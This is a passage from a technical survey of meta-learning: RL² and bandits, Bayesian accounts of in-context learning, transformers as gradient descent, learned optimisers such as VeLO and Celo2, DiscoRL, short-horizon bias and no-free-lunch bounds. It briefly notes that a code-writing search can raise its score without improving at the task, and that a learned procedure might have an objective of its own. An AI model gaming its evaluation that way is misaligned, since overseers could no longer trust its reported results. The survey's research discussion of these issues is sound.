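| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² can slightly outperform the Gittins index on short tasks because the index is optimal only when the pulls go on indefinitely. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) points out that a meta-learner can do better on a short task by exploiting sooner. In the same experiments, MAML needed too much computation to train on tasks of 500 pulls or more.

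On the largest task, RL² scored well below the Gittins strategy. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate that strategy directly, and it matched the Gittins score. The network could therefore carry out the better strategy, but the outer loop had failed to find it.

In the maze experiment, the agent's successful runs through small mazes took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. But the agent sometimes searched again for a target it had already found, and the average rose to about 43 in later episodes, beyond the two it had trained on.

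### Why training leads towards Bayesian prediction

The bandit table relies on Bayes' rule, although nobody built that rule into the network. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, show why training should produce the same predictions anyway. Let τ be a complete sequence of observations from one task, such as ten flips of a coin. Let π(τ) be the probability that the network gives to the sequence, which is the product of its predictions at each step. If the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, the average over tasks is

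$$-\sum_T p(T)\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid T)\log\pi(\tau)=-\sum_{\tau}P(\tau)\log\pi(\tau)$$

Here P(τ) is the overall frequency of the sequence τ across all tasks. The right-hand side equals the entropy of P, which the network can't change, plus a measure of the difference between P and π that is zero only when they are identical. The best possible network therefore gives every sequence the probability with which it occurs.

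Bayes' rule follows from this. At the mint, half of all first flips are heads, and 41 per cent of all coins give two heads in a row. A network that has these frequencies right must predict a second head with probability 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, the same answer as the explicit calculation. It doesn't need to compute the chance that the coin is heads-heavy, because the training data already reflect it. Nine tenths of the coins that land heads first are heads-heavy, and the network is trained on the flips that follow.

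Ortega and colleagues also show that, over a sequence of any length, the best network's total loss is at most −log p(T) higher than that of a predictor that knew the task from the start, where p(T) is the task's share of the training tasks. This limit is 0.69 for the mint and 6.9 for a task that makes up one in a thousand of the training tasks. There is no limit for a task that never occurs in training. Ortega and colleagues assume that the true task belongs to the training family.

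It also assumes that training finds the best network, so Mikulik and colleagues tested some trained networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal solution exactly. The networks behaved almost indistinguishably from that solution, and separate training runs converged on it.

Mikulik and colleagues then looked for the same computation inside the networks. They trained one network to translate the hidden states into the quantities that a Bayesian agent would track, and another to translate in the opposite direction. If the original network and the Bayesian agent compute in the same way, a translated state should lead to the same output as the original state. After translation, the two systems' states were similar, and so were their outputs. But the match between states alone is weak evidence, because it was often no better for trained networks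 than for untrained ones. They suspect that even random weights preserve enough of the input for a flexible translator to recover it.

For agents, *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar result, in which RL² mimics the Bayes-optimal policy if training reaches its optimum. Training didn't reach it in Duan and colleagues' 50-arm bandit. The Bayesian account describes the target of training, but researchers have to measure how close a particular network comes to it.

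### In-context learning in language models

Large language models also learn from their input. If a prompt lists "sea: mer", "dog: chien" and "bread:", a capable model will usually continue with "pain". It has inferred from two examples that the task is translation into French, without any change to its weights.

Such models get most of their training by predicting the next word in a huge collection of texts. Nobody designed this as meta-learning, but the loss has the form that Ortega and colleagues analyse. Each document acts as a task, with the words so far as the support set and the next word as the query. Next-word training is the outer loop, and reading the document is the inner loop, in which the model has to infer the language, subject and style. In a document that contains a list of translations, a model that picks up the pattern from the first few lines will make smaller errors on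 the rest, so training favours weights that let the model do this.

This makes language models a borderline case under Hospedales and colleagues' definition. Unlike pre-training on labelled pictures, next-word training scores the model after it has adapted to everything it has read so far. But no one chose the tasks, and the loss doesn't distinguish between inferring a pattern and already knowing the answer. A model might complete the French list because it memorised a similar one. The number of different tasks a network needs before it learns instead of memorising depends on the training data.

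The Bayesian explanation of in-context learning is much harder to check in language models than in small networks. Mikulik and colleagues could compare their networks with an exact solution because they had chosen the task distribution. No one can write down the distribution behind a collection of web pages and books, so there is no exact solution to compare a language model with.

### Do transformers carry out gradient descent?

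The Bayesian account covers what a network should predict, but not how it computes those predictions. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed a mechanism for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They argued that a transformer can use its activations to run gradient descent on a small model that exists only while the transformer processes the input.

The idea is easiest to see with a straight line through the origin, y = wx. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the question is what y should be when x = 3. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, changes w to 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1. The prediction is then 3. In general, one step from zero with step size η gives

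$$\hat{y}=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

Attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input, can compute the same sum. It compares the query x with each example's x and adds up the examples' y values, weighting each by how well its x matches the query. Here that gives 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. A second layer can take another step using the remaining errors, which raises the prediction to 4.5, closer to the correct answer of 6.

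This shows only that suitable weights exist. To find out whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention on random regression tasks. The trained networks closely matched gradient descent, both in their predictions and in how those predictions responded to changes in the input. In 2023 they extended the analysis to transformers trained to predict the next element of a sequence. If large models work in this way, they contain an optimisation process that nobody programmed, which bears on whether a learned procedure could have an objective of its own.

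The main objection is that the construction does not match real language models. Ordinary attention uses a softmax, which makes its weights positive and makes them add up to one, so it does not compute the sum above. Real models train on text, where examples are not neat pairs of numbers and most tasks are very different from linear regression. Reordering the examples often changes a language model's answer, but it does not change a single gradient step on all of them. Another objection is that several methods give nearly the same predictions on simple regression tasks, so a match with gradient descent does not rule out the others. The evidence for gradient descent is good for small linear transformers on regression tasks and much weaker for language models.

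### Guarantees for trained networks

Li and Yang (2026), in *Learning to Infer*, study networks that take in a whole data set and output a statistical estimate without changing their weights. They treat whether suitable weights exist and what training produces as separate questions. The training tasks are simulated data sets with known answers. With squared error as the loss, the ideal network outputs the posterior mean, the average of the possible answers weighted by their probability given the data.

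Li and Yang first prove that a network of moderate size can closely approximate maximum likelihood, the standard method, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable. Their network, which is not a transformer, repeatedly averages information from all the observations and uses the result to correct its current estimate. They stress that training need not find the solution in the proof.

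A second theorem therefore covers the network that training produces. It bounds the average squared distance between the network's estimate and the maximum likelihood estimate by the sum of four errors. These come from the finite number of training tasks, the limited size of the network, the difference between the posterior mean and maximum likelihood, and imperfect optimisation. If all four shrink fast enough as the data sets grow, the network becomes as accurate as maximum likelihood on large samples. The number of training tasks this requires grows only polynomially with the size of the data set.

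The theorem assumes that the optimisation error is small, but does not show that ordinary training makes it small. Duan and colleagues' 50-arm bandit shows why this matters. The guarantee also holds only on average over the task distribution, so the network can do badly on kinds of task that were rare in training.

In Li and Yang's experiments, the network was most useful when data were scarce, as the coin example suggests. For logistic regression with 250 observations, its mean squared error was about 32 per cent lower than that of maximum likelihood. With larger samples and a network of the same size, maximum likelihood was more accurate. The network also did well on real astronomical data, which its simulated training tasks may not have matched. When given samples of 500 or 1,000 records of possible pulsars, it produced estimates that were closer on average than those of maximum likelihood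 to the estimates Li and Yang obtained from a much larger set of records.

### From the Adaptive Agent to language agents

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which Jakob Bauer and colleagues presented in 2023, applied RL²'s approach on a much larger scale. It used a transformer as its memory and trained on a vast range of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Bauer and colleagues reported that it adapted to unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as people did, by experimenting and then using what it found. The test tasks were new but came from the same simulated world, so the result does not show that the agent could adapt to a different kind of environment.

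Hoppmann and Scholz name two techniques that helped training at this scale. An automated curriculum chooses tasks that suit the agent's current ability, and distillation trains a new agent to imitate an existing one before it continues training on its own. Both affect the outer loop, which was the bottleneck in Duan and colleagues' experiments.

Language models can already learn from their input, which seems useful for an agent, but next-word training rewards prediction and gives them no practice in choosing what to find out. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) notes that bandit tasks are more complex than prediction tasks because the model has to learn from its own experience and never sees the correct solutions. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models do not explore reliably without substantial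 help, and adds that reinforcement learning tends to leave them with a fixed strategy.

LaMer is a version of recurrent meta-reinforcement learning, used here to train Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. The model gets up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The input for the next attempt includes this reflection and a record of the earlier attempts. Training also gives each attempt credit for rewards from later attempts, multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt later they come. A failed first attempt therefore gets 0.6 of the reward if the second succeeds and 0.36 if only the third does, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would give it nothing.

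The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary method, on two puzzle games and a simulated shopping site. Both methods used the same number of attempts for each training update.

| Success rate in per cent | Ordinary training, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
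| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

Extra attempts hardly helped the ordinary agent, which mostly repeated itself. In MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than the ordinary agent on the first attempt but much better by the third, as one would expect of an agent that explores first and exploits later. Ordinary training is therefore better for those two tasks when the agent needs to succeed the first time. The comparison within three attempts also somewhat favours LaMer, because only LaMer trained for a series of attempts.

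The reflections mattered more than the full record of earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the reflections in the input, success in MineSweeper rose from 74.4 to 80.5 per cent. With only the record, success in Sokoban fell from 55.9 to 34.8 per cent. The inner loop in this system consists largely of notes the model writes to itself, so a person can read at least part of what it has learned, which isn't possible with the hidden state of a recurrent network.

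Jiang and colleagues also trained agents on four kinds of simulated household chore and tested them on two others. On chores that involved cooling an object, agents trained with LaMer succeeded 81.0 per cent of the time, and those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning 58.1 per cent. On chores with two objects to move, the scores were 50.2 and 36.0 per cent. Like the Adaptive Agent, these agents were tested on new tasks in a familiar setting. Training with LaMer took about twice as long as ordinary reinforcement learning, because each attempt can start only after the previous one ends.

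## Learning the update rule

MAML learns the initial weights but uses gradient descent for every step after that. A learned optimiser replaces gradient descent with a small neural network, which receives gradients from another network, the trainee, and returns changes to the trainee's weights. The meta-parameters φ are now the small network's weights, and the outer loop adjusts them according to how well the trainees perform after training.

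### From gradients to weight changes

Gradient descent changes each weight by its gradient times a learning rate. A learned optimiser uses a more flexible function U in place of that product:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-U_{\varphi}(g_t,m_t,\dots)$$

Here g is the current gradient and m stands for running averages of earlier gradients. The network can also receive the weight's current value, the loss, or the fraction of training completed. Adam, a standard hand-designed optimiser, has the same form, but its U is a fixed formula that divides the average gradient by a measure of the size of recent gradients.

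Suppose the last four gradients were 1, 1, 1 and 1 for one weight and −1, 1, −1 and 1 for another. Plain gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount, because the latest gradient is 1 for both. But the steady gradients suggest that the first weight is still some distance from a minimum, while the alternating ones suggest that the second is jumping back and forth across one. A rule that receives a running average of each weight's gradients can take a large step with the first and a small step with the second. An engineer chooses the ratio between these steps in a hand-designed optimiser, whereas a learned optimiser learns it from the trainees it has updated.

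A network that handled all of a trainee's weights at once would be enormous and fit only one trainee. In 2016 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues avoided both problems by applying one small recurrent network to every weight separately, with a separate hidden state for each. They trained it by backpropagating through the trainee's updates, 20 steps at a time. It beat Adam and other standard methods on problems like those it had trained on, such as small classifiers of handwritten digits. It also worked on somewhat larger classifiers, but failed when they changed the function that the trainee's artificial neurons apply to their inputs.

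### VeLO

The largest attempt to build a general-purpose learned optimiser came six years later with *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), which used about 4,000 TPU-months of computing. (A TPU is a Google chip for machine learning.) The models it trained during meta-training included image classifiers, language models and even other learned optimisers. This process took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 chips.

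VeLO splits the work between two networks to limit the computation in each step. A recurrent network processes each block of the trainee's weights as a whole, along with the loss and the fraction of training completed. It generates the weights of a second network, with only four units in each layer, which computes the change to each individual weight. The recurrent network requires more computation per run, but it runs less often because a trainee has far fewer blocks than weights.

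VeLO's meta-objective was the training loss at the end of a run. Most earlier work had used the average loss over the run, which favours quick progress at the start. Metz and colleagues found that targeting the final loss lowered it, but the loss could stall or even rise during the run. On each of 83 small test tasks, VeLO trained faster than Adam, although the researchers had tuned Adam's learning rate for each task and had not tuned VeLO. VeLO was more than four times as fast on about half of the tasks and more than sixteen times as fast on 14 per cent.

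These speed-ups did not hold up well on larger problems. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimisers at their default settings on four tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on only one task, predicting the properties of molecules. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its training loss was 0.105, compared with 0.047 for Adam, although its validation loss was the lowest of the six.

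They also dispute the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. Because VeLO is trained to reach a low loss at the end of training, a user has to specify in advance how many steps training will take. Rezk and colleagues found that VeLO reached the target training loss in time on an ad-click prediction task only when they set this number to three quarters of the full budget, and on the molecules only when they set it to the full budget. The stated number of steps therefore works like a hyperparameter whose best value differs between tasks.

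Rezk and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the original ones because Metz and colleagues compared VeLO only with Adam on MLCommons and drew most of their evidence from the 83 small tasks, which were more like the training tasks. Performance on less similar tasks matters because meta-training is only worthwhile if the optimiser then saves time on many new models. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) report in *Celo2* that VeLO failed to generalise to models with more than 600 million parameters, and those are the models on which faster training would save the most.

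### DiscoRL

A learned optimiser still needs a loss function to supply the gradients. In reinforcement learning, the choice of that loss is a large part of the algorithm. An agent gets rewards but no correct answers, so a designer has to decide what it should predict and how rewards should change its predictions and choices. Most algorithms have the agent predict its future reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) introduced a method that learns both what to predict and how to learn from those predictions. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed this approach into DiscoRL, published in *Nature*.

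A DiscoRL agent is a neural network that receives observations from a game. It outputs a probability for each action, a conventional estimate of future reward, and a list of further predictions with no preset meaning. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reused the method with 600 numbers in this list. A second network, the meta-network, receives a stretch of the agent's experience: its actions, its rewards, the points where episodes ended, and its outputs at each step. The meta-network does not receive the observations, so it can teach agents that play very different games.

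For each step, the meta-network returns the action probabilities and predictions the agent should have produced, called targets. It processes the experience from the last step to the first, so the target for an early action can depend on a later reward. The agent's loss is the distance between its outputs and these targets, and ordinary gradient-based training reduces this loss.

For example, suppose an agent gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each, and the meta-network returns a target of 0.7 for "left". One gradient step on the agent's two action scores, with a learning rate of 1, raises the probability of "left" to about 0.60. At first, the targets are arbitrary because the meta-network starts with random weights. The outer loop improves them by checking whether agents that follow them later earn more reward.

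It does this over a window of 20 updates. Let θ₂₀ be the agent's weights after those updates and J the reward it can then expect. The meta-gradient is

$$\nabla_{\varphi}J(\theta_{20})=\Big(\frac{d\theta_{20}}{d\varphi}\Big)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta}J(\theta_{20})$$

The right-hand factor is the change to the agent's weights that would raise its reward fastest, which the program estimates from fresh play. The other factor is how slightly different targets would have changed the weights, which the program computes by backpropagating through all 20 updates. The program averages the result over a large population of agents, each in its own environment, and uses the average to adjust the meta-network. The window then slides forward and each agent continues from where it was, so the meta-network trains on experienced agents as well as new ones. According to Gaspard, an agent in DiscoRL ran for between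 20 million and 200 million steps before being replaced.

Oh and colleagues discovered their first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They then froze it and used it to train new agents on the same games. The *Nature* paper reports an interquartile mean of 13.86, higher than that of any earlier reinforcement learning rule. This measure scales each score so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, discards the top and bottom quarters, and averages the rest. Because the outer loop had optimised the rule on these same games, 13.86 is a meta-training score.

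The tests on other environments are better evidence that the rule is general, because those environments were not used to discover it. Disco57 beat all published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. It was competitive on Crafter, a survival game, and came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, without using game-specific knowledge.

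Oh and colleagues next added ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks, to the training environments, for a total of 103. The resulting rule, Disco103, did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on the other benchmarks, reaching human level on Crafter. The improvement on ProcGen is less informative because ProcGen was now part of the training set, but Crafter and NetHack were still new to the rule. Oh and colleagues also ran the discovery process on 57 simple grid worlds, and that rule did much worse on Atari than Disco57. Both rules were discovered on 57 environments, so the variety and complexity of the environments must matter too.

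Oh and colleagues also found that some of the unlabelled predictions had come to represent upcoming large rewards. Others represented how random the agent's choices would soon be, which standard algorithms do not predict.

Discovery takes a lot of compute, though much less than meta-training VeLO. Gaspard reports that discovering Disco103 took 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, or about 170 core-months. The best version of Disco57 appeared after about 600 million steps per game, or about 34 billion steps in total.

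### Independent tests of the discovered rule

Google DeepMind released Disco103, and Gaspard used it to train small agents on two control problems and four Atari games. For the Atari games, the agents received the contents of the console's memory instead of the screen image. Each agent trained for four million steps. The table compares the average scores of five agents with those of DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from 2015. Higher scores are better.

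| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

DQN was ahead on four of the six tasks. These results suggest that the discovered rule won't necessarily beat an older one when the network is small and the training run is short. They don't contradict the *Nature* paper, in which the agents were much larger, learned from images and trained for longer.

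Gaspard also discovered a new rule on 16 artificial games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. With only 225 million steps of meta-training, the rule did better than the untrained meta-network on all 26 games tested, but worse than DQN on all 16 training games and all six tasks in the table.

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, studied how Disco103 works. The meta-network has a memory that carries over from one update to the next throughout an agent's life. Luo multiplied the rewards in Catch, a simple game with a falling ball, by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, and agents learned well across the whole range. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, agents learned well only with factors from 1 to 1,000. The rule seems to use its memory to adjust to small rewards, which engineers usually handle by rescaling the rewards beforehand.

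Another of Luo's experiments shows how a comparison of learning rules can mislead. Partway through training on Catch, Luo swapped the effects of the actions. Disco103 recovered much better than DQN, leading by 0.52 on a normalised measure of performance after the swap. But DQN was learning from a larger store of old experience, most of it from before the swap. With stores of equal size, DQN led by 0.09, and when Luo emptied DQN's store at the moment of the swap, it led by 0.32. The learned rule's apparent advantage came from the difference in how much outdated experience the two agents had kept.

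### Other ways to find a rule

Meta-gradients are only one way to search for an update rule. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods for learning the same components of reinforcement learning. The components included an optimiser, a complete rule like the one from 2020, and a penalty that discourages large changes in an agent's behaviour.

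Goldie and colleagues usually started with a neural network trained by evolution strategies, which change the network's weights at random and move towards the changes that work. They then tried distillation, training a second network of the same size or smaller to imitate the first. This needs no further interaction with the training tasks, because the inputs can be artificial. It sometimes improved the rule, perhaps because the copy smooths out quirks that the original had picked up from those tasks. They recommend trying distillation because it can improve performance with little extra computation.

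They also tried to turn the networks into short, readable formulas, but this did not scale well to rules with a memory or many inputs. One of the optimisers they studied has twelve inputs, including the depth of a weight within the network and whether the neuron it feeds has stopped responding. A formula using all of these is hard to find and probably no easier to understand than the network it would replace.

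Finally, they had the language model o3-mini propose rules as code after reading the scores of its earlier proposals. This found effective rules after testing only tens of candidates, whereas one run of the evolutionary search that produced the optimiser Lion tested 30,000 programs. But o3-mini needed a good hand-designed algorithm to start from. It is also a small model from early 2025, so the comparison probably understates what current models could do. Searching over code has its own problems, especially when a program can raise its score without getting better at the task.

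### When the training window is too short

DiscoRL scores a change to its rule after 20 updates, while an agent's training lasts for millions of steps. Such short windows can systematically favour the wrong rule. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem using a simple loss with steep and flat directions and noisy gradients, like the loss of a real network trained on small batches of data.

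In a direction with curvature a, let D be the expected squared distance from the minimum. The loss in that direction is aD/2, leaving out a constant that no learning rate can change. If the noise shifts the apparent minimum at random with variance 1, a step with learning rate α changes D to

$$D'=(1-\alpha a)^2D+\alpha^2a^2$$

The first term is progress towards the minimum, and the second is the error that noise adds. Suppose a steep direction has a = 1 and D = 0.01, so it is almost at its minimum, and a flat direction has a = 0.01 and D = 100. The steep direction contributes 0.005 to the loss and the flat one 0.5, so nearly all the possible improvement is in the flat direction.

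The learning rate that gives the lowest expected loss after one step is

$$\alpha=\frac{\sum a^2D}{\sum a^3(D+1)}=\frac{0.01+0.01}{1.01+0.0001}\approx 0.02$$

At this rate, progress and noise cancel out in the steep direction, and the loss in the flat direction falls by 0.0002. The distance in the flat direction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.0002 per step, so it takes about 5,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7). At a learning rate of 1, it would take about 100 steps, but the noise in the steep direction would immediately raise the total loss from 0.505 to 0.990. Optimising any meta-objective that measures the loss after one step will therefore rule out a learning rate of 1.

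The table compares a constant rate of 0.0198, the exact one-step optimum, with a schedule that uses a rate of 1 for 500 steps and then drops to 0.0198.

| Steps taken | Loss at a constant 0.0198 | Loss at 1, then 0.0198 after step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.486 | 0.567 |
| 500 | 0.415 | 0.500 |
| 600 | 0.399 | 0.014 |

The high learning rate looks worse at every point up to step 500, although by then it has almost converged in the flat direction. Noise in the steep direction hides this progress until the rate drops. Using a window of 500 steps would therefore still lead to the wrong schedule.

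Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a version with 1,000 directions. After 250 steps, the loss was 63.86 with a schedule that minimised the loss one step ahead each time, and 4.25 with one optimised for the loss at step 250. They also fitted learning rate schedules to a small classifier of handwritten digits, using windows of different lengths. After 20,000 steps, the schedule from a 100-step window gave a training loss more than a thousand times that from a 20,000-step window.

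The bias requires both noise and a difference in curvature. Wu and colleagues show that if either is missing, the rate that is best for the next step is also best in the long run. They also tried removing the noise from the look-ahead by using the same batch of data throughout each window, but this did not solve the problem. The outer loop chose rates so high that training became unstable, because the real training was still noisy.

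Optimising the outer loop more thoroughly does not help either. Wu and colleagues noticed in early experiments that a weak outer loop could get stuck at settings that happened to work well. A better outer loop would move on to the settings that scored best over the short window, which are worse over a full run. Few-shot learning does not have this problem because the user wants only a few steps of adaptation, so MAML's one-step window suits it.

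### Why longer windows are hard to use

The obvious solution is to make the window as long as the training run, but this takes more computation and can make the meta-gradient vanish or explode. As in MAML, each further update multiplies the meta-gradient by another factor, which in one dimension is 1 − αa. If αa = 0.1, the factor is 0.9, and after 100 updates the product is about 0.00003, so early decisions have almost no effect on the meta-gradient. If αa = 2.1, the factor is −1.1, and the size of the product is 6.7 after 20 updates, about 13,800 after 100, and about 10⁴¹ after 1,000.

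In 2019 Luke Metz and colleagues showed that this happens when people train learned optimisers. Short windows biased the meta-gradients, and long ones made them grow exponentially. In 2021 he and others traced the same problem in several other fields, including robotics and molecular simulation, to chaos, where tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the result. If each update doubles the difference between two training runs, a difference of one part in a billion becomes as large as the quantity itself after about 30 updates.

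The meta-objective then becomes extremely jagged as a function of φ, and its exact slope is of little use. Suppose the loss at the end of training is φ² + 0.1 sin(1000φ), which is a smooth bowl with small ripples. At φ = 1 the slope of the bowl is 2, but the ripples are so narrow that the exact slope nearby swings between −98 and 102 when φ changes by about 0.003. Backpropagation would compute these slopes correctly, but an outer loop that followed them would jump around almost at random.

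### Three remedies

Evolution strategies avoid the problem by measuring the slope over a wider distance. The program draws a random perturbation ε, runs the training once with φ + σε and once with φ − σε, and compares the losses:

$$\nabla_{\varphi}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\varphi+\sigma\epsilon)\big]=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L(\varphi+\sigma\epsilon)-L(\varphi-\sigma\epsilon)}{2\sigma}\,\epsilon\right]$$

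With σ = 0.1 and ε = 1, the bowl in the example gives (1.21 − 0.81)/0.2 = 2, and the ripples can change this by at most 1. Averaging over many perturbations removes that error. The method needs no backpropagation through the training run, but φ has many dimensions, so a good estimate takes many runs. VeLO's meta-training used this method and trained every trainee to the end for each estimate, which removes the short-horizon bias but helps explain the 4,000 TPU-months.

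Persistent evolution strategies can update φ several times within a run without introducing that bias. The program splits the run into short windows and draws a new perturbation for each. The loss in the second window depends on both perturbations, because the first one changed the trainee that enters the second window. If the perturbations were 0.1 and −0.3, an ordinary truncated method would multiply the second window's loss by −0.3 alone. The persistent method multiplies it by the running sum, −0.2, to include the first perturbation's delayed effects. The estimate is then unbiased for the smoothed loss over the whole run, but it gets noisier in later windows as the sum grows.

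This has greatly reduced the compute needed to meta-train learned optimisers. Moudgil and colleagues used the method, with windows of 50 steps, to meta-train Celo2 in 4.5 GPU-hours on small classifiers of images eight pixels wide. Celo2 then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than those classifiers. Celo2 matched or beat AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with the same amount of tuning. It also remained stable for 50,000 steps on ImageNet, although its meta-training runs had lasted at most 2,000.

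Celo2 succeeds partly because it learns only the direction of each update and how to divide it among the weights. The user sets the overall step size and its schedule, which short windows distorted in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Celo2 also uses a hand-designed step from Muon, a recent optimiser that adjusts whole matrices of weights at once.

The outer loop can get too little information about late training even when its estimate is unbiased. Moudgil and colleagues drew the length of each run from a distribution that favours short ones, between 100 and 2,000 steps. Every run therefore includes the first 100 steps, but only about 23 per cent reach step 1,000. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, argue that this wastes computing time on early steps that the optimiser already handles well. Their method, ELO, saves the trainee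 at the point where its loss was lowest and often starts the next run from there. Because this made meta-training unstable, they also had the learned optimiser imitate a hand-designed one at first and gradually removed that guidance.

With ELO, Celo2 reached a lower loss than both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the ELO version did better than the original Celo2 but worse than Muon. Meta-training took less than seven GPU-hours.

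A learned value function is a third way to account for what happens after the window. An engineer trains another network to predict a trainee's eventual performance from its current state, and the outer loop uses the prediction in place of the rest of the run. In the two-direction example, this network would have to rate the trainee with a loss of 0.500 at step 500 well above the one with 0.415. The prediction is itself a proxy, so the outer loop may come to favour update rules that lead to states the network overrates. DiscoRL's discovery process also trains a value function, but that function estimates the reward still to come in the current game. It doesn't predict how later updates will change the agent, so the meta-objective still covers only 20 updates.

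Even when the outer loop takes accurate account of the whole training run, designers must still choose what it should measure at the end. In Huang and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the learned optimisers overfitted with the data augmentation that suited AdamW and needed much stronger augmentation to do well on new pictures. This may be because meta-training rewards a low loss on the trainee's own task without testing how well the trainee generalises.

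## What the training tasks teach and what they leave out

VeLO lost much of its advantage on problems unlike its training tasks, and the rule that DiscoRL discovered on grid worlds did poorly on Atari games. Some loss is unavoidable because a learned procedure can only exploit regularities that its training tasks share, and relying on them worsens performance wherever they don't hold.

### No free lunch

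In 1996 David Wolpert proved a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for learning algorithms. He scored each algorithm only on inputs missing from its training data, counting each prediction as right or wrong. He then averaged the scores over all possible functions from inputs to outputs, weighting each equally, and assumed that the choice of training inputs did not depend on the function. Averaged this way, all algorithms make the same number of errors, including one that guesses at random.

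For example, suppose there are three possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, so eight functions are possible. A learner sees the labels of the first two inputs and has to predict the third. Whatever labels it sees, exactly two of the eight functions fit them, and those two give the third input different labels. Any fixed rule for predicting the third label is therefore right for four functions and wrong for the other four.

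If each task is drawn from these functions with equal probability, practising on a million tasks would not help with the next. But if the tasks come only from the four functions in which the third label equals the first, a meta-learner could learn this rule after a few tasks and then predict the third label perfectly. The same rule would be wrong every time on the other four functions. Any gain from meta-learning therefore comes from structure that the tasks share, and it makes predictions worse on tasks with the opposite structure.

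The same holds for coins. Giving equal weight to every possible sequence of heads and tails is equivalent to flipping a fair coin. If a mint made only fair coins, two flips of a coin would match half the time. The outer loop would therefore set the learner's matching probability to 0.5, and the learner would make the same prediction whatever flips it had seen.

The theorem does not rule out a method that works on nearly every problem people care about. Almost all the functions in Wolpert's average look like random noise, and real problems are far more regular.

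### How many tasks, and how many examples of each

Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, a paper first published in 2000, worked out how much data a learner needs to find shared structure when it exists. In his model, tasks come from a fixed distribution, which he calls an environment. The learner picks one representation for all the tasks and fits a simple predictor to each task on top of it. With n training tasks, the number of examples needed from each grows no faster than

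$$a+\frac{b}{n}$$

Here a is the number of examples the learner would need for one task if it already had the right representation, and b measures the complexity of the set of representations it chooses from. In a neural network, a grows with the number of features and b with the number of weights that compute them.

The table uses a = 50 and b = 5,000 as illustrative values and leaves out constant factors.

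| Training tasks | Examples needed per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,050 | 5,050 |
| 10 | 550 | 5,500 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 55,000 |

The total is 50n + 5,000 examples, so the tasks share the 5,000 needed to find the representation. A hundred learners that each started from scratch would need 505,000.

These savings apply to the training tasks. The guarantee covers new tasks only if the number of training tasks also grows in proportion to b. With b = 5,000, that would mean thousands of tasks, however many examples each one has. A new task would then need only about 50 examples.

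Both figures are upper bounds, so real learners may need less. Baxter cites an experiment in which a similarity measure trained on 400 Japanese characters worked for learning 2,600 others. Halving the permitted gap between training error and true error roughly quadruples both bounds.

The guarantee applies to the average over tasks. If the best predictors that the representation allows have an average error of 5 per cent, up to one task in ten could still have an error of 50 per cent or more. A small gap between training and true error is also useless if both errors are large. Someone must still choose a set of representations that contains a good one, a choice Baxter calls the learner's hyper-bias. If every representation in the set allowed all possible functions, experience of other tasks could not help the learner narrow them down, so it could not reduce the number of examples the learner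 needs.

New tasks must also come from the same environment as the training tasks. Testing on held-out tasks does not check this. In the scheme Hoppmann and Scholz describe, the training, validation and test tasks all come from one distribution, so a learner can pass the test and still fail on tasks from a different one.

### A fair coin from another mint

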